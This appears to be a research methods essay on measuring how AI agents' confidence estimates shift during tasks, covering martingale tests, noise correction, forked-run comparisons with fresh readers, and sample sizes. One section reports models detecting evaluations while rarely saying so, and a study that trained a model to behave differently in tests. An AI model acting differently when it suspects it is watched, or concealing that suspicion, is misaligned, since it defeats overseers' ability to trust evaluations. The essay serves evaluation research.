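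Suppose an agent's estimate goes from 0.70 to 0.40, back to 0.70, to 0.40 and to 0.70 again. Its movement is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, but its uncertainty hasn't fallen. This can happen to a rational agent that meets conflicting evidence. But if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average over many runs, the agent is over-reacting. Too little movement suggests that it under-reacts or is entrenched. In Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft, more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events moved their beliefs 20% too much by this measure. In betting-market prices for sports events, movement nearly equalled the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid changes.

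The test has a blind spot, which is easiest to see for a single step. The expected excess movement is

(2*p* − 1) × (*p* − average next estimate)

The test statistic is zero whenever the initial confidence *p* is 0.5, so an agent that always goes from 50% to 75% would pass even though the rise is predictable. The test detects a tendency to drift towards or away from 50%, so it works best alongside a simple check of the average change.

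### Over-reaction to experimental data

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to models that received new data at every step. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched sets of real measurements for the best candidate, such as the combination of ligand, base and solvent that works best in a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed three to ten experiments and then received the recorded results. GPT-5-mini estimated, from the model's reasoning, the probability the model assigned to each option being part of the best candidate.

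The models over-reacted at every step, with a negative slope and excess movement, and showed no entrenchment. Their beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones. The pattern was similar when Akke and colleagues replaced chemical names with generic labels or disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and trees. It also appeared in beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose, so the judge's reading of the reasoning can't be the only cause.

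The models kept proposing experiments close to ones they had already seen. Akke and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the data in the conversation, because models with access to a statistical tool explored more widely when the list of past results was removed.

### Drift without new evidence

Beliefs can also shift when the only new text is the model's own answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all earlier answers still in view. They read the probability of every option directly from the model. For Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with answers sampled in the ordinary way reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to match its own later probabilities.

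Some of the drift may come from the unusual format. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered normally, but 50% when it answered repeatedly with no sampled answers to start from. With five starting answers, its accuracy returned to 78%, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can have stable beliefs without being well calibrated.

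### Why does the direction differ?

The models in He and colleagues' study reasoned from their own arguments with no new outside evidence, whereas those in Akke and colleagues' study received measurements in every round. This may explain why the first group became entrenched and the second over-reacted. Background knowledge seems to matter less, because the second group still over-reacted when the chemistry was disguised. But the two studies also used different models and judges, and nobody seems to have run both kinds of task on the same model.

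The strength of the evidence could matter too. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. An agent with the same tendency might change its confidence too much after a stray warning and too little after a decisive test failure. If the two kinds of evidence were averaged together, these errors could cancel out and make the agent look rational.

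Other studies of language models suggest that the type and length of the task also matter. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B predicted the next value of a series over 40 rounds. It over-reacted most when changes in the series were temporary and least when they were permanent. This pattern would be expected if the model treated every change as lasting. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount early in repeated games, but too little later.

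On some tasks, models show no error in how they update their confidence. In one scenario of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave final estimates close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own starting beliefs and ratings of the evidence. In another part of that study, though, at least three quarters of each model's final estimates were 95% or higher, which leaves little room to detect an error.

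### How noise imitates over-correction

Random error in the first estimate is enough to produce a negative slope. Suppose an agent's real confidence stays at 40% on half its tasks and 80% on the rest. Each time somebody asks, the agent gives a figure that is 10 points too high or too low, at random.

| Real confidence | First estimate | Average second estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
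| 40% | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | −10 |

Regressing the change in confidence on the first estimate gives a slope of −0.20. An evaluator would conclude that the agent over-corrects, although its real confidence stayed the same.

Asking for the first estimate twice solves the problem. The evaluator runs two copies of the agent from the same point in the task, so that neither sees the other's figure. One copy's figure, A, sorts the tasks into high and low, and the other copy's figure, B, is the starting point for measuring the change. When A is 90%, the agent's real confidence is 80%, so B averages 80% and so does the later estimate. The average change is now zero, as it should be. The corrected slope is

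Cov(later estimate − B, A) / Cov(B, A)

Averaging several first estimates reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging four would still leave a slope of about −0.06 in this example.

Noise also inflates movement, because each measured change contains the errors of two estimates. If every error has variance σ², each step adds 2σ² to the expected movement, or 0.02 in this example. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random swings may be real changes in a person's belief, in which case the test correctly counts them as irrational. For an agent, such swings are inconsistency, which an evaluator looking for bias needs to measure separately.

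Akke and colleagues had only one set of beliefs per step, so they used the previous step's beliefs in place of a second set. They checked the method on a simulated rational agent with noise added to its reported beliefs. Before correction, the slope was −0.035 and the excess movement was 0.024, both of which would wrongly suggest over-reaction. After correction, neither differed significantly from zero. The real models still over-reacted after the same correction. However, the correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. If a judge repeats part of its mistake at the next step and the mistake then fades, some of the negative slope caused by these errors will remain.

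He and colleagues did not correct for noise. Independent errors push the slope down, so they can't explain the positive slopes in that study and may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

### How much do repeated estimates vary?

*Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of a confidence request on 100 questions, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. One asked the model to "rate your confidence", and the other asked it to give a confidence score with its answer. Scores were fairly stable across the two wordings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. If the remaining variation is random error of equal size under both wordings, it would produce a slope of −0.12 to −0.16 even in a model whose confidence never changed. That slope is larger in magnitude than any of the three averages He and colleagues reported.

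Like AUROC, a correlation ignores any change that affects all estimates equally. Ghosh and colleagues note that most confidence benchmarks use a single prompt template, which assumes that wording doesn't matter. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was not very robust to changes in the prompt, though it was more stable in larger models.

Models can give different answers even to identical requests. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models three questionnaire items twice with the same prompt. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of valid pairs, and their correlation was only 0.55. The answers were ratings of statements about personality and attention, so they don't show how much probability estimates would vary.

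Repeated requests are still necessary when a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). Numerical effects and unannounced model updates can change the answer. A provider may also return a stored copy of an earlier response, which would make the model look perfectly consistent.

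### Testing the published agent data

The drop in confidence in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study was predictable. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, and the rises in other runs were too small to offset the falls. Since confidence dropped by similar amounts in successes and failures, someone could have predicted the fall without knowing anything about the patch. Random noise that averages zero can't explain the fall, because it wouldn't shift the mean.

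The movement test would work badly on these falls. Suppose every Claude run had followed the averages exactly, from 58% to 37% to 17%. Total movement would be 0.084 and uncertainty would fall by 0.103, so the test would indicate too little movement. The drop from 58% to 37% crosses 50% and ends not far below it, which counts as over-reaction. The drop from 37% to 17% moves away from 50%, which counts as under-reaction and more than cancels the first drop. The average change is a much clearer measure here.

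A predictable fall in confidence may still be a sensible response to a bad starting estimate. The assessors began far too confident, and GPT's average fell towards its true success rate of 35%. All 100 tasks also came from one benchmark, so a rational assessor that didn't know how hard the benchmark was might find signs of difficulty in nearly every run and lower its estimate each time. The 100 falls would then share a cause and be weaker evidence of irrationality than 100 independent ones. This explanation works less well for Claude, because its average fell to 17% when 27% of its attempts succeeded. It also can't explain why confidence rose among Barkan and colleagues' Claude Sonnet agents, which were overconfident from the start.

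Deep-research agents, which search the web to answer hard questions, come closer to what a rational agent would do. *Last Step Matters* compared their confidence at the last step with their average over the first 70% of the run. Last-step confidence was 15 points higher than that average in runs that ended with a correct answer and 6 points lower in the others. About 40% of runs succeeded, so confidence rose by only 2 or 3 points on average across all runs. The estimates also became much more informative, with their AUROC rising from 0.60 at the halfway point to 0.85 at the end.

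The estimates improved late partly because the agents often abandoned one line of search for another. They did so at least once in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, one of the benchmarks, so an early estimate often reflected a search that had no bearing on the final answer. An assessor reading half-finished coding work has no moment comparable to a search agent finding the answer.

### What a predictable change leaves open

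These tests measure whether an agent's estimates are consistent over time, not whether they are accurate. An agent that answers 50% at every point passes both tests, and so does one that never changes its estimate because it never looks at its test results. An agent can also pass despite a bias in favour of its own choices, since that bias can cancel the fall in confidence that should follow picking the option with the highest estimate. Both tests are valid only if every estimate concerns the same claim and the evaluator keeps failed runs in the average.

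The tests also do not identify the cause of a predictable change. Suppose an agent's estimates average 60% before it edits the code and 70% afterwards. It might have become more confident because it chose the edit, because the second prompt sounded more encouraging, or because its first estimate was too cautious. Any one of these could add 10 points to every estimate, and the tests would then show the same average change of 10 points and the same slope of zero.

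## How can an evaluation tell updating, bias and inconsistency apart?

To find out why an agent's estimate rose, an evaluator has to vary one possible cause at a time. Since a language model works only from the text in its context, the evaluator can save a run, copy it, and ask each copy a different question.

### One run, many copies

Suppose a coding agent has read an issue and the code, and has described two possible fixes, A and B, without picking one. The evaluator saves the conversation and the files at this point and makes copies. The evaluator asks the agent one question in each copy, records the answer and discards the copy, so no estimate can influence a later one. Kumaran and colleagues took advantage of this in their quiz experiments.

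The table shows what each copy has seen and what the evaluator asks. The last column gives invented averages for the example below.

| What the model has seen | Question | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both fixes, no choice yet | Will you succeed? | 0.58 |
| Both fixes, no choice yet | If you apply A, will it work? | 0.70 |
| Both fixes, no choice yet | If you apply B, will it work? | 0.40 |
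| Its own announcement that it will apply A | Will A work? | 0.76 |
| Its finished patch for A, with no test results | Will A work? | 0.77 |
| Its finished patch and the test results | Will A work? | 0.88 |
| Fresh reader: the same patch, with no test results | Will A work? | 0.70 |
| Fresh reader: the same patch and test results | Will A work? | 0.82 |

The fresh reader is a new instance of the same model. It gets the issue, the code, the agent's notes and the patch in a user message because models judge work more leniently when it appears in their own turn.

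In further copies, the evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the agent to apply fix A or fix B, so the agent carries out an action it didn't choose. The prompt should mention the coin. Otherwise, the agent may assume that the evaluator picked the fix because it works.

The evaluator also repeats every request several times, each time in a new copy, and tries more than one wording. All questions about A should define success the same way, for example as "the hidden tests pass with this patch and no later changes".

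The save point must come before the agent has settled on a fix. The evaluator can check this by letting 20 copies continue from that point and counting their choices. If all 20 pick A, the agent had probably committed already, and the evaluator should save the run earlier.

### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Legitimate updating | Choice-supportive bias | Self-attribution bias | Inconsistency |
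|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before the choice and after the announcement | No change without new reasoning | Rise | Rise | Scatter, or a shift that depends on wording |
| B before and after the agent picks A | No change without new reasoning | No rise | No rise | May shift together with A |
| Agent and fresh reader on the same patch | Same estimate | Agent higher | Agent higher | No steady gap |
| Agent and fresh reader, when a coin picked the fix | Same estimate | Same estimate | Agent higher | No steady gap |
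| Agent and fresh reader after test results | Both respond alike | Earlier gap remains | Earlier gap remains | No steady gap |
| Repeats of one request | Close agreement | Close agreement | Close agreement | Wide scatter |

The coin toss separates bias towards a chosen fix from bias towards the agent's own work. When a coin chooses the fix, the agent has no choice of its own to favour, but it may still overrate the patch it wrote. The question about B helps to detect wording effects, because a later prompt that simply sounds more encouraging should raise the estimates for both fixes.

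More than one explanation can be true at once, so the evaluator has to estimate how much each contributes.

### Splitting a rise of 30 points

The invented averages come from runs where the agent picked A. The estimates with test results cover only the runs where the tests passed. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the earlier averages were the same whether or not the tests later passed.

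| Stage | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From "Will you succeed?" to "If you apply A, will it work?" | 0.58 to 0.70 (+0.12) | Choosing among options |
| Announcing and applying A | 0.70 to 0.77 (+0.07) | Unexplained |
| Seeing the tests pass | 0.77 to 0.88 (+0.11) | Feedback |

The 12-point rise is legitimate because it matches the earlier two-fix example, in which an unbiased agent's estimate rises from 0.58 to 0.70 when it picks A. The evaluator can confirm this by checking the runs in which the agent picked B, where the estimate should fall to 0.40.

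Of the next 7 points, 6 appear when the agent announces its choice, although it has learned nothing new, and 1 appears when it writes the patch. The fresh reader saw the same patch and still gave 0.70, so on average the patch gave no reason to be more confident. If the reader had given 0.74, 4 of the 7 points would count as updating.

The coin-toss copies show what kind of bias this might be. If the agent's confidence in A is 0.71 when a coin picked A and 0.77 when the agent picked it, about 6 percentage points depend on the agent having made the choice. If its confidence is 0.77 in both cases, the cause is more likely to be leniency towards its own work.

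The agent's reaction to the tests looks reasonable. The passing tests raised the reader's estimate from 0.70 to 0.82, which multiplies its odds by 1.95. Multiplying the agent's odds at 0.77 by the same factor gives an estimate of 0.87, and the agent gave 0.88. Most of the 6-point gap that remains between agent and reader was therefore there before the tests ran. (A real analysis should do this for each task, because averages don't follow Bayes' rule exactly.)

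By the martingale property, an average rise of 11 points would be suspicious if it also covered the runs with failing tests.

### Does the agent know something the reader doesn't?

The agent's extra 7 points may be a bias, or the agent may have information that the reader lacks. Only real outcomes can show which. If A works in 70% of the runs where the agent picked it, the reader was right on average and the agent was too confident. If A works in 77% of them, the agent had information that the reader missed.

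The success rate alone often won't be enough, because the agent's and the reader's estimates may both be badly wrong. If A works in only 40% of runs, the agent's estimates are worse on average, but they could still contain information about which patches work. The evaluator should therefore check whether patches succeed more often when the agent's estimate exceeds the reader's by a larger amount. Suppose the reader gives 0.70 in every run, while the agent gives 0.72 in half the runs and 0.82 in the rest.

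| Agent's excess | Success rate if the excess is accurate information | Success rate if it is only bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 72% | 70% |
| 12 points | 82% | 70% |

The reader's estimates contain random errors too, which can make the agent seem better informed than it is. Even if both have the same information, combining their two noisy estimates gives better predictions than using one alone. An evaluation can account for this by adding a second fresh reader. The agent has private information only if combining its estimate with the first reader's improves predictions more than combining the two readers' estimates does.

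*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a similar standard for self-knowledge, under which a model must predict its own outputs better than an equally informed outside model can. Results on whether models meet it are mixed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions would be correct. When they saw only the question, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and about equally good at predicting Llama's. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answers.

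Some apparent self-knowledge may come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over models that predict themselves better than other models can predict them. Critics argue that this happens because models predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. Using the same model as agent and reader removes this difference in similarity. If the reader gets all the text the agent had, it should miss very little, because the agent has no other record of its work.

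### Shifts that appear when nothing has changed

For more than fifty years, psychologists studied how choosing affects preferences by having people rate or rank items, choose between two they had placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item usually rose and the rejected one fell. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change.

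The same statistical effect can lead to wrong conclusions in studies where a model rates options, picks one and rates them again. The choice reveals a preference that the first ratings were too imprecise to show.

Chen and Risen tested the argument by having some people choose too late for the choice to affect their rankings. In their first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. Chen and Risen added how many places the chosen print had risen to how many the rejected print had fallen. In the second study, 100 students made one such choice, knowing they would receive the print they picked.

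| When people chose | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Between the rankings | 2.20 places | 1.94 places |
| After both rankings | 1.75 places | 0.94 places |
| Difference | 0.45 places | 1.00 place |

A choice made after both rankings can't have caused a change between them, so only the difference between the groups could be an effect of choosing. That difference wasn't statistically significant in the first study and was borderline in the second (p = 0.06). The older method would have shown a clear effect in both.

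Comparing choosers with people who never chose doesn't solve the problem if the researcher excludes choosers who picked the print they had ranked lower, as researchers often did. When Chen and Risen excluded these people from their first study, the higher-ranked print appeared to gain significantly from being chosen, although the comparison that included everyone had found no such effect.

They also offered a proof that, under a few mild assumptions, the old design always produces a spurious positive effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a counterexample in which the spurious effect can be negative. They agree that the design is flawed, because a sound measure would show zero when preferences stay the same. But they argue that decades of positive results probably still reflect something real, and they cite an experiment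 by Sharot and colleagues that avoids the flaw. Its participants came to prefer the options they believed they had chosen, even though the experimenter had fixed the choices in advance.

An evaluation of agents can easily have the same problem, because evaluators will want to study difficult choices. If they keep only the tasks on which the agent first rates both fixes equally, the agent's next estimates will tend to favour the fix it picked, even if its opinion never changed.

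To correct this, the evaluator can use the same method that removes noise from the martingale tests, selecting the difficult tasks with one copy's estimates and using another copy's estimates as the baseline.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi also describe a way to randomize choices while people still choose freely, and it could work for agents. The experimenter randomly decides whether an item should be chosen or rejected, then pairs it with something much worse or much better. An evaluator could pair fix A with a fix that obviously fails, or with one that is obviously superior, and then ask about A alone. The agent will nearly always make the planned choice, but it will still be using its own judgment.

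### Earlier numbers, ceilings and hidden reasoning

An agent that can see its earlier estimate may repeat it. An evaluator who asks for all the estimates in one conversation could then miss a real change, or find agreement that wouldn't appear if each estimate were requested separately. To measure this anchoring, the evaluator can insert an invented earlier estimate, such as 40% in some copies of the conversation and 90% in others, and see how far the next answer moves towards it.

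Estimates close to 100% have little room to rise. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before acting averaged 99% in Kaddour and colleagues' study, so even a strong bias could have raised the average by only 1 point. Random errors near the top of the scale also tend to push estimates down, which can look like a loss of confidence. It's better to use tasks where the agent starts between about 20% and 80%, again selected with estimates that don't serve as the baseline. The evaluator should also report how many answers were 95% or higher.

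Hidden reasoning makes the comparison with the fresh reader harder to interpret. If the agent reasoned at length before choosing A and can still draw on that reasoning, it may be justified in being more confident than a reader who can't see it. Researchers often can't show the reader this reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that in many cases its evaluators had no access to models' reasoning, or only to summaries. Some systems also remove the reasoning from the agent's own later context, as happened in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. The agent and the reader then have the same information, apart from whatever the agent can infer from having made the choice.

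With open models, the evaluator can avoid this difficulty by saving the reasoning and giving it to the reader. But one-sided reasoning could persuade the reader too, which would shrink the gap even though the agent's confidence was unjustified. To detect this, the evaluator can give one reader everything the agent wrote and another only the issue, the code and the patch. If the first reader gives higher estimates but predicts success no better, the reasoning persuaded that reader without providing useful information.

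### Models that suspect a test

A model may answer differently if it thinks it is being evaluated. For example, it might give more cautious estimates because it expects somebody to check them. If this lowered every estimate by the same amount, the differences between conditions would still be correct. But the effect could vary between conditions, because some look more artificial than others. An agent whose software tests return no results for no apparent reason has more cause for suspicion than one that is still reading code.

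A model's suspicion that it is being tested is hard to measure from what it writes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, citing tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Discarding the runs where a model mentions a test would therefore leave most of the suspicious runs in the data.

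Anthropic also looked for signs of test awareness inside the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of its audit transcripts scored high for this awareness. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same after saying they were being tested, and another that trained a model to behave differently in tests.

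*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) shows a practical way to handle the problem when comparing models' responses to hints in a user's message and in a tool's output. It reported the rate of stated suspicion separately for each. The averages were 2.7% for user messages and 0.9% for tool outputs, so suspicion could have contributed to the difference in responses. The difference remained after excluding the suspicious runs, and for some models it grew slightly.

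An evaluator of confidence could do the same, and also ask separate copies of the agent in each condition how likely it is that they are being evaluated. They can make the condition without feedback look more natural by asking for the estimate before the tests run, instead of running them and hiding the results.

### Hard tasks, late steps and foresight

Even when an agent's later estimates predict success well, they may contain no information about how its current attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP (October 2026), lists three reasons why a step in a successful run might get a higher estimate than a step in a failed one: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the run may be at a different stage.

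Hathidara separates these with four versions of AUROC:

- **Pooled** compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed one, so all three reasons can contribute.
- **Between-task** gives every step the average estimate for its task, so it measures only whether the agent knows which tasks are easier.
- **Within-task** compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty.
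- **Depth-matched within-task** also compares only steps with the same number, so the result depends only on foresight about the attempt.

He compares the agent with a baseline that uses only the step number, giving earlier steps higher scores. The baseline works because failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failed run. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, which succeeded in 20% of its attempts at 128 household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld.

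| AUROC | Agent, all steps | Step number only, all steps | Agent, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Between-task | 0.88 | not reported | 0.83 |
| Within-task | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Depth-matched within-task | 0.63 | 0.50 | not reported |

A baseline that only counts steps scores higher than the agent's pooled 0.74. Over the first three steps, that baseline falls to chance, so step numbers can't explain the agent's 0.69 there. Most of that score reflects knowledge of which tasks are easy. The agent also shows some foresight about individual attempts, but much less.

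Hathidara then trained the model to give better estimates. It made six attempts at each training task, and every step's estimate *c* earned a reward based on the result of its attempt, *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

On average, this reward is highest when the estimate equals the true chance of success. Four versions of the training combined it with other terms, mainly to discourage extreme or identical estimates.

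| Measure on new ALFWorld tasks | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 48% | 8% to 16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |
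| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% to 20% |

Much of the improvement in calibration came from the model learning to lower its estimates to reflect how rare success was. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts were longer. But discrimination improved too. After training, the model's first-step estimates were lower for tasks it was likely to fail, even though the environment had not yet responded to any action. Training that rewarded only the correct format did not noticeably improve calibration or discrimination.

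Training did not make the model better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen this as the main test in advance, and no version passed it. The within-task measure needs at least one success and one failure on a task, so the averages in the last column cover different tasks before and after training. One version's average rose from 0.61 to 0.66, but its score fell by 0.09 on the seven tasks that could be scored both times. The four comparisons rested on only 7 to 13 tasks each, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline.

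The results on TextWorld's text adventures were a little more encouraging. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over whole runs. Hathidara couldn't determine whether the gains came from better estimates or from the model stating an estimate more often. A 14-billion-parameter model's pooled AUROC on ALFWorld rose from 0.70 to 0.73, an increase within the margin of error.

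He also trained the small model on recorded runs in three environments, including the simulated shopping site WebShop. Pooled AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored higher in two of the three environments. After he removed what those two features could predict, the trained estimates still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. Training with six different rewards gave similar results on WebShop.

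The same comparisons would help explain a change in confidence. Suppose an agent's estimates predict success better after it writes a patch than before. If they only get better at predicting which tasks it will solve, the agent has learned that some tasks are harder than they looked. If they also get better at predicting which attempts at the same task will succeed, the agent can tell its good patches from its bad ones. An evaluator can only distinguish these cases by running each task several times from the same saved point.

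### How many tasks are enough?

The number of tasks needed to detect an average shift depends on how much the change varies from task to task. For a comparison of two estimates on the same tasks, the usual formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the changes. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level. For a shift of 0.05 and an SD of 0.25, *n* = 7.84 × 0.0625 / 0.0025 = 196 tasks. With the same SD, detecting a shift of 0.10 would require 49 tasks.

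The invented example needs more than 196 tasks because its averages cover only the runs where the agent picks A. If the agent picks A 60% of the time, the evaluator has to start with about 327 tasks to end up with 196 where it does. Studying the change after passing tests would take about 400 tasks, since the tests pass in about 81% of the runs where the agent picks A.

Repeating each request and averaging the answers reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.25 includes random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each estimate. Averaging four repeats at both points lowers the variance of the changes from 0.0625 to 0.0288, which reduces the number of tasks needed from 196 to 90. Each repeat takes only a short reply from a saved run. Repeating whole attempts at the same task helps less, because they tend to turn out alike. If half the variance comes from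 the task, 500 attempts spread evenly over 100 tasks provide about as much information as 167 independent tasks.

The next table applies the same formula to published studies, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points in each. The actual standard deviations differ, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Study | Tasks or questions | Smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
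| Kaddour and colleagues | 100 | 7 points |
| Hathidara, ALFWorld | 128 | 6 points |
| Kumaran and colleagues, o1-preview | 150 | 6 points |
| Khullar and colleagues, some tests | 200 to 250 | 4 to 5 points |
| Barkan and colleagues, long coding tasks | 499 | 3 points |
| Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | 2,000 | 2 points |

Most of these samples are large enough to detect the 15- to 20-point biases found in quiz experiments. They may be too small to detect the 7-point rise in the invented example, or large enough to detect it but too small to show how much each of several causes contributed.

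Tests that use real outcomes need far more data. In the example where success rates were 72% and 82%, an evaluator would need about 550 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaddour and colleagues had only 22 successes for Gemini 3 Pro, which is one reason their AUROC figures are so uncertain.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that confidence stayed the same. With 196 tasks and a standard deviation of 25 points in the change in confidence, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.5 points either side of the average change. An estimated rise of 2 points would be compatible with anything from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 5.5.

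### What to report

Readers need the following to judge whether a shift in confidence is updating, bias or inconsistency:

- The model's exact version, the dates of the tests, the reasoning settings, and whether earlier reasoning stayed in the agent's context.
- The full wording of every request, what counted as success, and whether later repairs were allowed.
- Where in the run the evaluator saved it, and how often copies from that point picked each option.
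- What the fresh reader saw, including any reasoning or test results that the agent had and the reader lacked.
- The average estimate in every condition, with the changes for the same tasks and their confidence intervals. Intervals should treat all attempts at one task as a group, as Hathidara's do for his live tests.
- ECE and AUROC at each point, along with the success rate and the result of a baseline that knows only the step number.
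- How much repeated and reworded requests differed, and how many answers were missing or at least 95%.
- How often the model suspected a test in each condition, and how the evaluator measured this.
- How many tasks and runs the evaluator excluded at each stage, and why.
- Which comparison the evaluator chose as the main one before seeing the results, and how it turned out.
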